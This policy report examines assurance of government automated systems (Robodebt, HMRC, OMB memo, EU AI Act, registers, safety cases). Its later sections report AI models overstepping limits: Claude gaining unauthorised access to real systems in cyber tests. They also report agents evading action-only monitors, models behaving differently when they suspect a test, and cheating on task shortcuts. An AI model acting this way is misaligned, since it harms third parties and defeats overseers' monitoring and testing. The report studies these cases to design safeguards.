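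Ministers argue that the old system slowed decisions and blurred responsibility. Departments know their own work best, and if NISTA keeps the same staff, each remaining project could get more than twice as much attention. Projects that need Treasury approval still face scrutiny of their spending and must share data with NISTA.

The main argument against the cut is that departments now manage the assurance of their own projects. Self-checking can fail badly, as when HMRC changed its child benefit scheme without approval from any senior official. A cost threshold is also a poor guide to harm. Michigan's fraud software cost $52 million and led to about 40,000 wrong accusations. But the old portfolio did not select projects by potential harm either.

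The government mainly loses early warning about cost. A £900 million system that later doubles in price would start outside the portfolio, and such cases are more common than most budgets allow for because IT costs have a heavy tail. The government can add a very high-risk project in exceptional circumstances, but only if someone recognises the risk first.

The British government also has little evidence on whether its finished projects worked. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) cites an April 2025 review that found only 34% of major projects had good evaluation plans. The rest had a combined whole-life cost of £456 billion. These figures cover only plans, so the share of finished projects with a good evaluation may be lower.

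Major projects must now publish their business cases and log their evaluation plans in a public registry. The government had meant to complete its improvements by March 2026. In May the Evaluation Task Force still listed the work of giving NISTA enough expertise to scrutinise evaluations as incomplete. The Task Force plans to report on progress across the portfolio by March 2028. NISTA collects its quarterly evaluation data from projects in the portfolio, so that data may no longer cover the hundred or so projects that have left. Without evaluations, nobody can tell whether projects that passed their gates did better than those that struggled.

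### Lawyers, bias tests and staff

The lawyers who doubted Robodebt in 2014 were right, but the proposal that went to ministers left out the legal problem. Legal advice stopped the scheme only in 2019, when it came from the Solicitor-General and a court case was pending. A rule that ministers must see the lawyers' own words would have made the 2014 warning harder to omit, although a minister could still have ignored it.

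Approval by an in-house expert is also weak evidence that a system is sound. Amsterdam's data protection officer approved the welfare model that later failed its pilot. The city's council of benefit recipients had objected, but it could only advise.

Bias tests have found problems, and their effect has depended on who could act on the results. Amsterdam dropped its model. Sweden's social insurance agency was free to disagree with its critics. DWP published its fairness analysis three years after its advance payments model went live, and kept the model.

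Staff complaints work best for faults that staff can see. Reports from clinicians helped to halt the veterans' rollout in 2023, though far more slowly than in the Swedish region of Västra Götaland, which stopped its rollout within three days. Clinicians in Spokane could not report missing referrals because they did not know the referrals were missing.

### Canada's impact assessment

An impact assessment requires officials to describe a system's likely effects before they use it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce an impact level, which determines what other safeguards the department must apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production,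 and to review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Government of Canada guide on the directive's scope exempts changes such as a security patch or a straightforward move to cloud hosting. A department must do a new assessment when it significantly modifies a system it built or bought after 1 April 2020. A Canadian department that dropped a check of payroll records and searched five years of travel instead of one, as HMRC did, would probably have to update its assessment answers.

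The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, so Robodebt would have needed a published assessment. That might not have stopped it, because departments answer the questions about their own systems. The officials who left averaging out of a proposal to ministers might have described it just as vaguely on a form.

Canada's assessments have been compulsory since April 2019, and Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the federal police and departments including employment, transport and veterans' affairs had completed them. The compliance rate can't be calculated from the published assessments, because they leave out systems that departments should have assessed but didn't. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the policy's challenges.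 A department can comply by publishing its assessment the day before launch, which leaves outsiders no time to object.

The directive binds federal departments, but Canada has no general AI law. Its AI bill died when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide. A privacy bill introduced in June 2026 leaves AI out but would create some duties for automated decisions.

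### The American memo and its deadline

In April 2025 OMB, the White House's budget office, gave federal agencies 365 days to apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI. Before launch, an agency must test the tool under realistic conditions. It must also complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and an accountable official signs. After launch, the agency must monitor the results and train the people who use the tool. It must also provide human oversight, let affected people seek a human review or appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. An agency that does not comply must stop using the tool, a requirement that few of the other checks include.

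Many systems are not subject to these duties. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover Robodebt's averaging or Michigan's logic trees even if an American federal agency ran them. Limited pilots are exempt once the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a recorded stage were in a pilot or not yet deployed. The rules can wait for systems still in development, but a pilot can already affect people, as HMRC's did when it stopped payments to eligible families.

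The federal AI risk management deadline fell on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Labor had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Homeland Security had not published updates, though Homeland Security did so in July (FedScoop, 2026).

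Some agencies complied by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot tools, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Between 2024 and 2025, according to Brookings, agencies downgraded 32 uses they had previously listed as affecting rights or safety, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. They upgraded eight others. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency argued that the tool was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

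Many of these changes may be correct, since an office assistant doesn't necessarily make decisions about people. But an agency that misjudges its own tools is rarely challenged. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

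Formal waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos. The tool did not need the waiver because the department had rated it as not high-impact. Agencies probably avoid waivers because of the memo's procedures. The chief AI officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and renew it every year. A finding that a tool is not high-impact goes to the agency's own chief AI officer, and OMB sees it only on request. Agencies must publish summaries of both waivers and findings.

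In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, made the exemption easier to use. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's advice that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. The office thought agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the job.

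That exemption depends on careful human review, and the evidence on whether such review catches errors is mixed. Agencies also need staff to do the reviewing. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If other agencies are in the same position, some tools may be exempt because of a review that nobody has time to carry out.

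Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its latest directive, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the White House memo should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can grant them without independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

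### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, but public bodies don't have to follow them yet. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and many tools for policing, migration, education and the courts. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public body must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and it must register the use.

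These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready and that companies and agencies would struggle to show compliance without them. For another 16 months, a benefits office can launch a risk score without the Act's assessment, though data protection and equality law still apply.

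The Act treats advisory software more strictly than the American memo does. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does a minor task, such as preparing a file, and does not materially influence the decision. But it always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, so a welfare fraud score would stay in the category even if an official made every decision. Suppliers classify their own systems, so the classification depends at first on someone with an interest in the result, as it does under Canada's directive.

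The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, including experiments and systems they had stopped using. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and they rated most of them as minimal risk. The auditors concluded that the organisations had an incentive to choose a low rating. They also found that the organisations did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were performing as expected, sometimes because nobody had set a goal.

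### Registers as a duty to disclose

A register tells people that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge its scores. Britain introduced its transparency standard in November 2021, but use of it grew slowly until the government made it compulsory for departments. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* counts over 70 records in May 2025, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later outside count, has 136.

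Departments met their own deadline at the end of 2025. The government only began helping other public bodies map their tools in July 2025, and councils can choose whether to take part. Of the 36 records the UK government published in the months before May 2025, only ten came from local government and the devolved administrations combined.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows officials to withhold information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to cheat. Those are reasonable grounds for some omissions, but the public cannot judge whether a particular one is justified. DWP withheld details in 17 fields of the record for its advance payments model.

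When auditors checked in 2024, the Dutch public register contained only 5% of the 433 AI systems. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet accepted that progress was still insufficient and that this weakened oversight of high-risk uses, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025). Australia has required agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that University of Sydney researchers could find no statement for 30 bodies that might be covered. The agency running the policy considered those bodies out of scope.

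An AI inventory entry can be complete and still contain little useful information. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that descriptions in the American inventories are typically one sentence long. GAO found that Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information but little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are more critical, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has missed even the minimal standards. An earlier GAO audit found that one of the department's two cybersecurity entries was not AI.

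None of the major failures described so far came to light through an official register, but this is weak evidence against registers because most of those failures happened before registers existed. A register would do more to prevent harm if each entry included a measured error rate and the date of the last test, so that a reporter or a claimants' group could see which tools to question first.

### Auditors, courts and journalists

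Auditors can look for problems without waiting for someone to be harmed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covered software used for tasks such as awarding housing benefit and deciding who was medically fit to drive. The six that failed included algorithms used by the police, the migration directorate and the national identity data office. The government had no basic standard for algorithms, so the auditors first had to write one in consultation with many public bodies.

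*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) reports serious gaps in six of the nine algorithms. These gaps had survived whatever checks the six organisations used themselves. The auditors used a risk analysis to choose one system from each of nine organisations, so the result does not show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. Even if they had chosen at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

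Inspectors got a similar result at the Dutch probation service, which used software to estimate the risk of reoffending. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the software relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and underestimated the risk in most cases, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The inspection quickly led the service to stop using the tools, but the errors had already affected real assessments.

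Audit offices can usually only recommend changes. The agency running the veterans' health record programme agreed with its auditors but left the work undone for a long time. Congress gave the audits more force by withholding part of the funding. Auditors also depend on others to widen an investigation. After Rotterdam's audit office criticised the city's fraud model, the Dutch interior minister decided not to order a national investigation into local governments' algorithms, according to Compact, a magazine published by the consultancy KPMG.

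A court can order an agency to stop, but first someone harmed must discover the error, find a lawyer and pursue the case for years. An agency can also settle the individual's claim, as the Australian government tried to do in one of the Robodebt cases. Courts can also make the damage worse. For years the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit. It was interpreting the law, so testing the software would not have changed its view.

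Journalists were faster in several cases, including Oregon's. Reporters also tested New York's business chatbot long before the city's auditors published their findings. But press coverage does not oblige a government to act, and New York kept the chatbot running for almost two more years. Reporters need a system they can see or a source willing to talk, so they are more likely to find a bad chatbot than a faulty score inside a benefits office.

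These checks often work in sequence. In the Robodebt and Dutch childcare cases, press reports and complaints made the problem public, and courts and official inquiries later established what had happened. Each step took months or years, and officials kept collecting money in the meantime. An agency could limit the damage by suspending debt collection as soon as a credible outside body raised a serious doubt. If the doubt proved unfounded, the agency would lose some time and perhaps some revenue, whereas families who lose their income may never recover.

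### Is assurance only paperwork?

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes the American memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures. Critics of assurance worry that officials then treat the procedure as the goal, completing the paperwork and launching the system they had already chosen.

There is good evidence that agencies can meet reporting requirements without exposing problems. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the reporting fields for 90 high-impact uses, but it did not apply the same safeguards to the chat tools that clinicians were using to write patients' notes. HMRC gave the data-sharing board accurate results from a process that HMRC had already decided to change. Sydney researchers warned that Australian agencies can comply with the transparency standard without giving the public any meaningful information.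 Filling in forms also takes time that staff could spend testing the software.

The usual reply is that paperwork becomes a formality when agencies face no consequences for doing it badly. The Sydney researchers asked the Australian government to consider consequences for agencies that ignore the policy. The American deadline gives this reply some support, because the threat of having to switch off a tool led some agencies to stop or withdraw uses they had kept running until then. The White House first issued similar rules in March 2024, but several agencies had still not finished applying them two years later.

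The same deadline also led agencies to relabel tools, so stronger penalties alone could make things worse by giving agencies more reason to avoid a high-risk label. Under the American memo, the chief AI officer is responsible for promoting the use of AI and for deciding which practices to waive. That officer can overrule a colleague's low rating at any time but has little reason to.

A better arrangement would have an outside body recheck the risk ratings and test results of a random sample of systems each year, including systems rated low-risk and software that follows fixed rules. The Dutch auditors have already shown that finding faults is feasible without the power to suspend a system, but the outside body would need that power to stop faulty systems. Random selection would also show how often agencies rate their own systems too low, which no government can now estimate.

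The body would have to be independent in practice. American agencies rely on outside assessors to confirm that cloud computing services are secure, but the companies being assessed pay those assessors (Dudley 2026, *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*). A public inspectorate with its own budget would avoid that conflict of interest, though it would have to compete with those companies for the few people who can do the work.

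## What do the records imply for assuring more capable systems?

An agency that adopts a more capable system needs to check its own conduct as closely as it checks the software. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Past failures came largely from law, data, staffing and management.
2. Better models do not repair these faults by themselves.
3. More capable systems add failures of their own.
4. Assurance must therefore cover both the institution and the model.

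The claim about past failures holds up fairly well, since neither the model nor its training data was a main fault in six of the ten cases compared earlier. But only one of the ten involved generative AI. If governments hand more of the work to models, the models will probably cause a larger share of the failures. Whether better models could also fix the older faults is more debatable.

### What better models could repair

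A capable model could catch some bad data. For example, current models may do well at the payroll check that HMRC considered too hard for its temporary staff. HMRC could test this with little effort by running a model on the 4,183 matches that experienced staff checked in the pilot and counting how often the model agreed with them.

Robodebt is a harder case for this view, because lawyers had warned officials before the launch. Officials left that warning out of the proposal to ministers, and they could have left out a model's warning too.

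Models can also introduce errors into accurate records. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews about AI in the British public sector, a participant described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary contained something "completely different", and the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. This is one second-hand account, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

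Explanations would have helped in Australia, where the debt notices left out the calculation. If claimants had been told that the department spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights, they might have spotted the mistake. But an explanation can be clear and accurate even when the rule it describes is unlawful. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) presents a method for checking explanations of benefit decisions against the law, tried on CalFresh, California's food stamp programme. This method could catch an explanation that conflicts with the statute, but it would not detect a wrong income figure.

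People who challenge a decision also need the records behind it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts disputes over government benefits by how much evidence the challengers could obtain. In seven disputes, including Robodebt, Michigan's fraud findings and the Dutch childcare scandal, challengers had full access and succeeded. Challengers had only partial access in the lawsuit against the suppliers of Michigan's software and in the federal investigation in Allegheny County, and both were still unresolved. Access may not have caused the successes, because an inquiry or court that takes a complaint seriously can also demand the records.

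### Cheaper software

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented example of AI cutting the cost of a large software job. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, moved 535,496 lines of its code to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

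The Bun project already had tests with more than a million checks that worked whatever language the program was written in, and an engineer who knew the code watched the work closely. VA has no such starting point for VistA, because officials could not fully define what its many versions do. Models might help work that out, but someone would still have to decide which version's behaviour was right.

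A faithful rewrite also keeps the original's mistakes. Bun's rewrite carried over a small counting error that surfaced only after the move. An exact rewrite of the Robodebt software would have cost less but raised the same false debts.

Programming is often a minor part of the bill. Oracle, which supplied the software, accounted for only 42% of VA's commitments on its health records by March 2025. Using AI to write code should save a larger share of the cost of small custom systems. AI might also reduce the worst overruns, if these come from faults that spread between connected components and agents can repair the components quickly. The large studies of IT overruns are no test of this, because they cover projects that finished before generative AI arrived.

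### Failures that capable systems add

An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistakes do damage only if someone acts on them. The clearest public examples come from security testing, not government services. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

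In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It had first said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. After closer analysis it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and had continued the task even when this could cause harm. Its testing before release had not revealed behaviour this serious.

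These incidents required both human errors in setting up the tests and models misusing the access they had. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. A benefits agent would face a milder version of the problem if it were told to clear a backlog and one claim lacked a required document. A clerk would stop and ask, but an agent that puts finishing the task first might find a way round the requirement.

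Monitoring can catch some of this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and that several properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the research. In one simulation where the monitor saw only the agent's actions, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got past its limits unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused the task in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

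An agency should therefore rely first on limits that do not depend on a monitor. For example, an agent without the technical authority to stop a payment cannot stop one, whatever its reasoning. The US tax agency's supplier described such a limit when it said its agents could not make final decisions or pay out money.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether the run was an evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and the results would then overstate how well it normally behaves. But a model can also consider the possibility without changing its behavior.

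Research on whether models do change their behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

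A small experiment by a forum contributor found that a model behaved differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

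Test results can therefore mislead in either direction, and the direction may change with the next model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. That finding covers only these newest models, so a department that buys an older or cheaper one cannot assume that it applies.

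One way around the problem is to run the agent on real claims while staff make the decisions. The agent's decisions go into a log and nobody acts on them, so its errors can't hurt claimants. Because the claims are real, the agent has few ways to tell the trial from ordinary work. But the method can't show how claimants would respond to the agent's letters, or how staff would behave once they relied on it.

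### What agent benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, and buyers often use the scores to choose a model. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether any existing benchmark measures what a government needs to know about an agent. They drew six criteria from theories of public administration and automation. A benchmark should test meaningful tasks, link them into a whole process, keep them realistic and include work that governments do. It should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

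The team searched more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all six criteria. Only eight tested a linked process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. Of the papers they analysed, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

Some of these counts are uncertain because a language model did most of the sorting. The researchers checked it against 54 papers they labelled by hand. The model's labels agreed poorly with theirs on whether a benchmark covered a linked process. It labelled benchmarks as covering one about three times as often as they did, so the true number may be below eight. It also labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector, so it may have missed some benchmarks. The main finding is more reliable because a benchmark must report both cost and fairness to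 pass. The search does not include benchmarks published in 2026.

General benchmarks still help an agency rule out weak models. For the final choice, a benefits office could build its own test from closed claims that experienced staff have rechecked. The rechecking matters because an agent scored against the Michigan agency's original fraud findings would have received a top score for repeating them, including the wrong ones.

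### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, in which a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The writer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be tested.

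For a benefits agent, the top claim might be that it wrongly refuses, cuts or delays payments no more often than present staff do, for one type of benefit claim and up to a stated number a week. The table divides this into narrower claims, each based on a past failure.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| The rules the agent applies are lawful | A written legal opinion that ministers have seen | Robodebt |
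| The records mean what the agent takes them to mean | Sampled records checked against people's real circumstances, region by region | Flight data and Northern Ireland families |
| The agent makes no more wrong refusals than staff do | The same claims decided both ways, then rechecked by a separate team | Michigan's fraud findings |
| Errors do not fall mainly on one group | Error rates for each group, from live applications | Amsterdam's welfare pilot |
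| People can correct a mistake before they lose income | Correction times measured in a trial | Child benefit suspensions |
| The agent cannot exceed its permissions | Technical limits that testers have tried to break | Claude's access to real systems during tests |
| Staff can take the work back | A rehearsed return to the old process | VA hospitals that stayed on faulty software |

The comparison with staff works only if the agency knows how often its staff are wrong, and few agencies have measured this as Amsterdam did. An agent can also pass by matching staff who follow a bad process. Michigan's staff applied the same rules as the software, so an agent that matched them would still have made tens of thousands of false accusations.

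Some arguments that Lee and colleagues describe are weak on their own. One is that a system is safe because it follows a recognised framework. VA could have argued this from its completed compliance forms while clinicians used chat tools that the forms did not cover. Another is that a new version is safe because it resembles one that worked. HMRC reasoned this way when it moved from its pilot to its rollout. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons get weaker as the two systems diverge.

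They also note that an outside supplier may update a model in ways the owner does not control, so the system in use may no longer be the one the agency tested. A safety case therefore needs to state which model version it covers and expire when that version changes.

Lee and colleagues apply their method to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Their example shows that an agency can write a safety case, but not that safety cases reduce harm. The agency that wants to launch a system usually writes its safety case, and the officials who described Robodebt to ministers could have written a persuasive one. A safety case is most useful when a reviewer who can refuse approval looks for flaws in it.

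### What a clean test record proves

A trial with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

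*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

HMRC's pilot opened 3,656 enquiries and wrongly suspended payments. Even with no failures, a trial of that size would only give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/3,656, or 0.08%. That allows about 820 failures per million cases, or about 5,700 among the 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million cases without a failure.

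The bound gets worse quickly when the assumptions fail.

| Trial | Upper bound | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,656 independent cases, no failures | 0.08% | 820 |
| The same, with one failure | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| No failures seen, but reviewers notice only half of them | 0.16% | 1,640 |
| Cases in groups of ten that all succeed or fail together | 0.82% | 8,200 |
| 125 cases from one region, no failures | 2.4% | 24,000 |

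A benefit system can realistically fail a whole group at once, because one misread rule affects everyone it covers. The row with 125 cases matches roughly the number of Northern Ireland residents in HMRC's pilot. A trial's overall results can look reassuring even when the trial provides almost no protection for a small group.

The bound also holds only if nothing changes. A new model, data source or form makes the old cases weaker evidence, and a cautious agency would start counting again. At 50 cases a week, reaching 3,656 would take 73 weeks, and a supplier may well replace its model in that time. Clean records therefore can't be the main defence against rare, severe failures, and the agency also has to limit how much damage one failure can do.

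### Practices that follow from the failures

The table lists seven practices, the failure that suggests each one, and the evidence that it helps.

| Practice | Failure behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost and time from finished projects | VA's latest cost estimate is 3.5 times its 2019 figure | Some |
| Increase volume in steps | HMRC went from 2,000 enquiries in seven weeks to 22,000 in the next seven | Plausible only |
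| Get fresh approval after any change | HMRC moved the payroll check after its pilot | Plausible only |
| Set stop rules in advance | Robodebt continued for almost three years after the first press reports | Some |
| Measure wrong decisions against citizens | 93% of the fraud findings that Michigan reviewed were wrong | Good for finding errors |
| Report incidents | VA's safety reports had no category for AI | Plausible only |
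| Keep a working fallback | VA hospitals kept using the new records during a three-year pause | Some |

Forecasts based on finished projects were more accurate than common alternatives in one direct test, but that test did not cover large government IT projects. Such a forecast also does not stop a project once costs rise, so the agency should set a spending limit at the same time.

Amsterdam's welfare pilot is the best evidence for stop rules, and the American deadline adds a little more. A useful rule sets a numerical threshold and specifies who must act when it is crossed. For example, a named official might have to halt suspensions if more than one in ten affects an eligible family. HMRC's pilot, at 39%, would have triggered that rule before the rollout began.

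Random rechecks have repeatedly found errors that complaints did not reveal, as in the 22% of asylum summaries that failed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a hypothetical welfare system. It recommends separately measuring the false positives that harm vulnerable people, and argues that agencies should not shift too much of the burden of correcting errors onto applicants. Outsiders can do some of this measuring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a working public employment system using five years of real decisions, and notes that few deployed systems have been independently evaluated. Measuring errors doesn't oblige anyone to act on them, so a recheck also needs a stop rule.

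Fallbacks worked in two very different cases, Västra Götaland's hospitals and England's exam grades. They can be expensive. VistA and related work, for example, cost about $770 million a year. For an agent that handles claims, the fallback is mainly trained staff, so an agency that cuts those jobs to pay for the agent loses its fallback.

The case for increasing volume in steps is mostly arithmetic. HMRC's capped restart has gone better so far, but the department restored the payroll check and delayed suspensions at the same time, so the cap's own effect is unknown. The records are good evidence that changes can invalidate a pilot's result, but they contain no clear case in which a second approval caught the problem. The approval should name the data, staff checks, forms, volume and model version, so that everyone knows which changes require a new approval.

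Early incident reports can be useful even when they are wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in some tests by AISI, a public body, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, listed three changes it would make before restarting, and resumed most of the work about two months later. This was a working stop rule with a condition for restarting, but AISI set it only after the incident.

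### The cost of waiting

Delay also hurts people. If the county in Grimon and Mills's trial had kept the risk score from its staff until every objection was settled, more children there would have been hospitalized with injuries. The survey scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) present the trade-off for welfare. In one, AI cuts the time to assess a claim from weeks to days, but the remaining officers cannot keep up with the decisions and citizens struggle to challenge mistakes.

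Delaying an agent's deployment can add more to claimants' waiting time than the agent's errors would. Suppose an agent cuts the time to decide a claim from 28 days to two in an office that receives 10,000 claims a month. Each month without the agent then adds 260,000 days of waiting across all claimants. If the agent wrongly refuses an extra 1% of claims and each mistake takes 180 days to correct, its errors add 18,000 days a month. By this rough calculation, the errors would add as much waiting as the delay if the agent wrongly refused an extra 14% of claims or so.

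On those figures the office should launch soon after a short trial, because rechecking a few hundred claims would show whether the increase was anywhere near 14%. But the calculation treats a day of wrongful refusal as no worse than a day of waiting. Someone with no income for six months may lose their home, while most people can get through another 26 days. If each day of wrongful refusal counts ten times as much, the limit falls to 1.4% and the trial has to be several times larger.

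Increasing the volume in steps also takes time. Going from 50 cases a week to HMRC's peak of 5,240 requires seven doublings, which would take 14 months with a two-month wait for results at each level. An agency could shorten that by letting the agent approve straightforward claims from the start, while staff make every decision to refuse or stop a payment. Most claimants would get the faster service, and the slow testing would apply only to decisions that can take away someone's income. Wrong approvals would still cost public money, and some claimants would have to repay it, so the office would need to recheck a sample of approvals.
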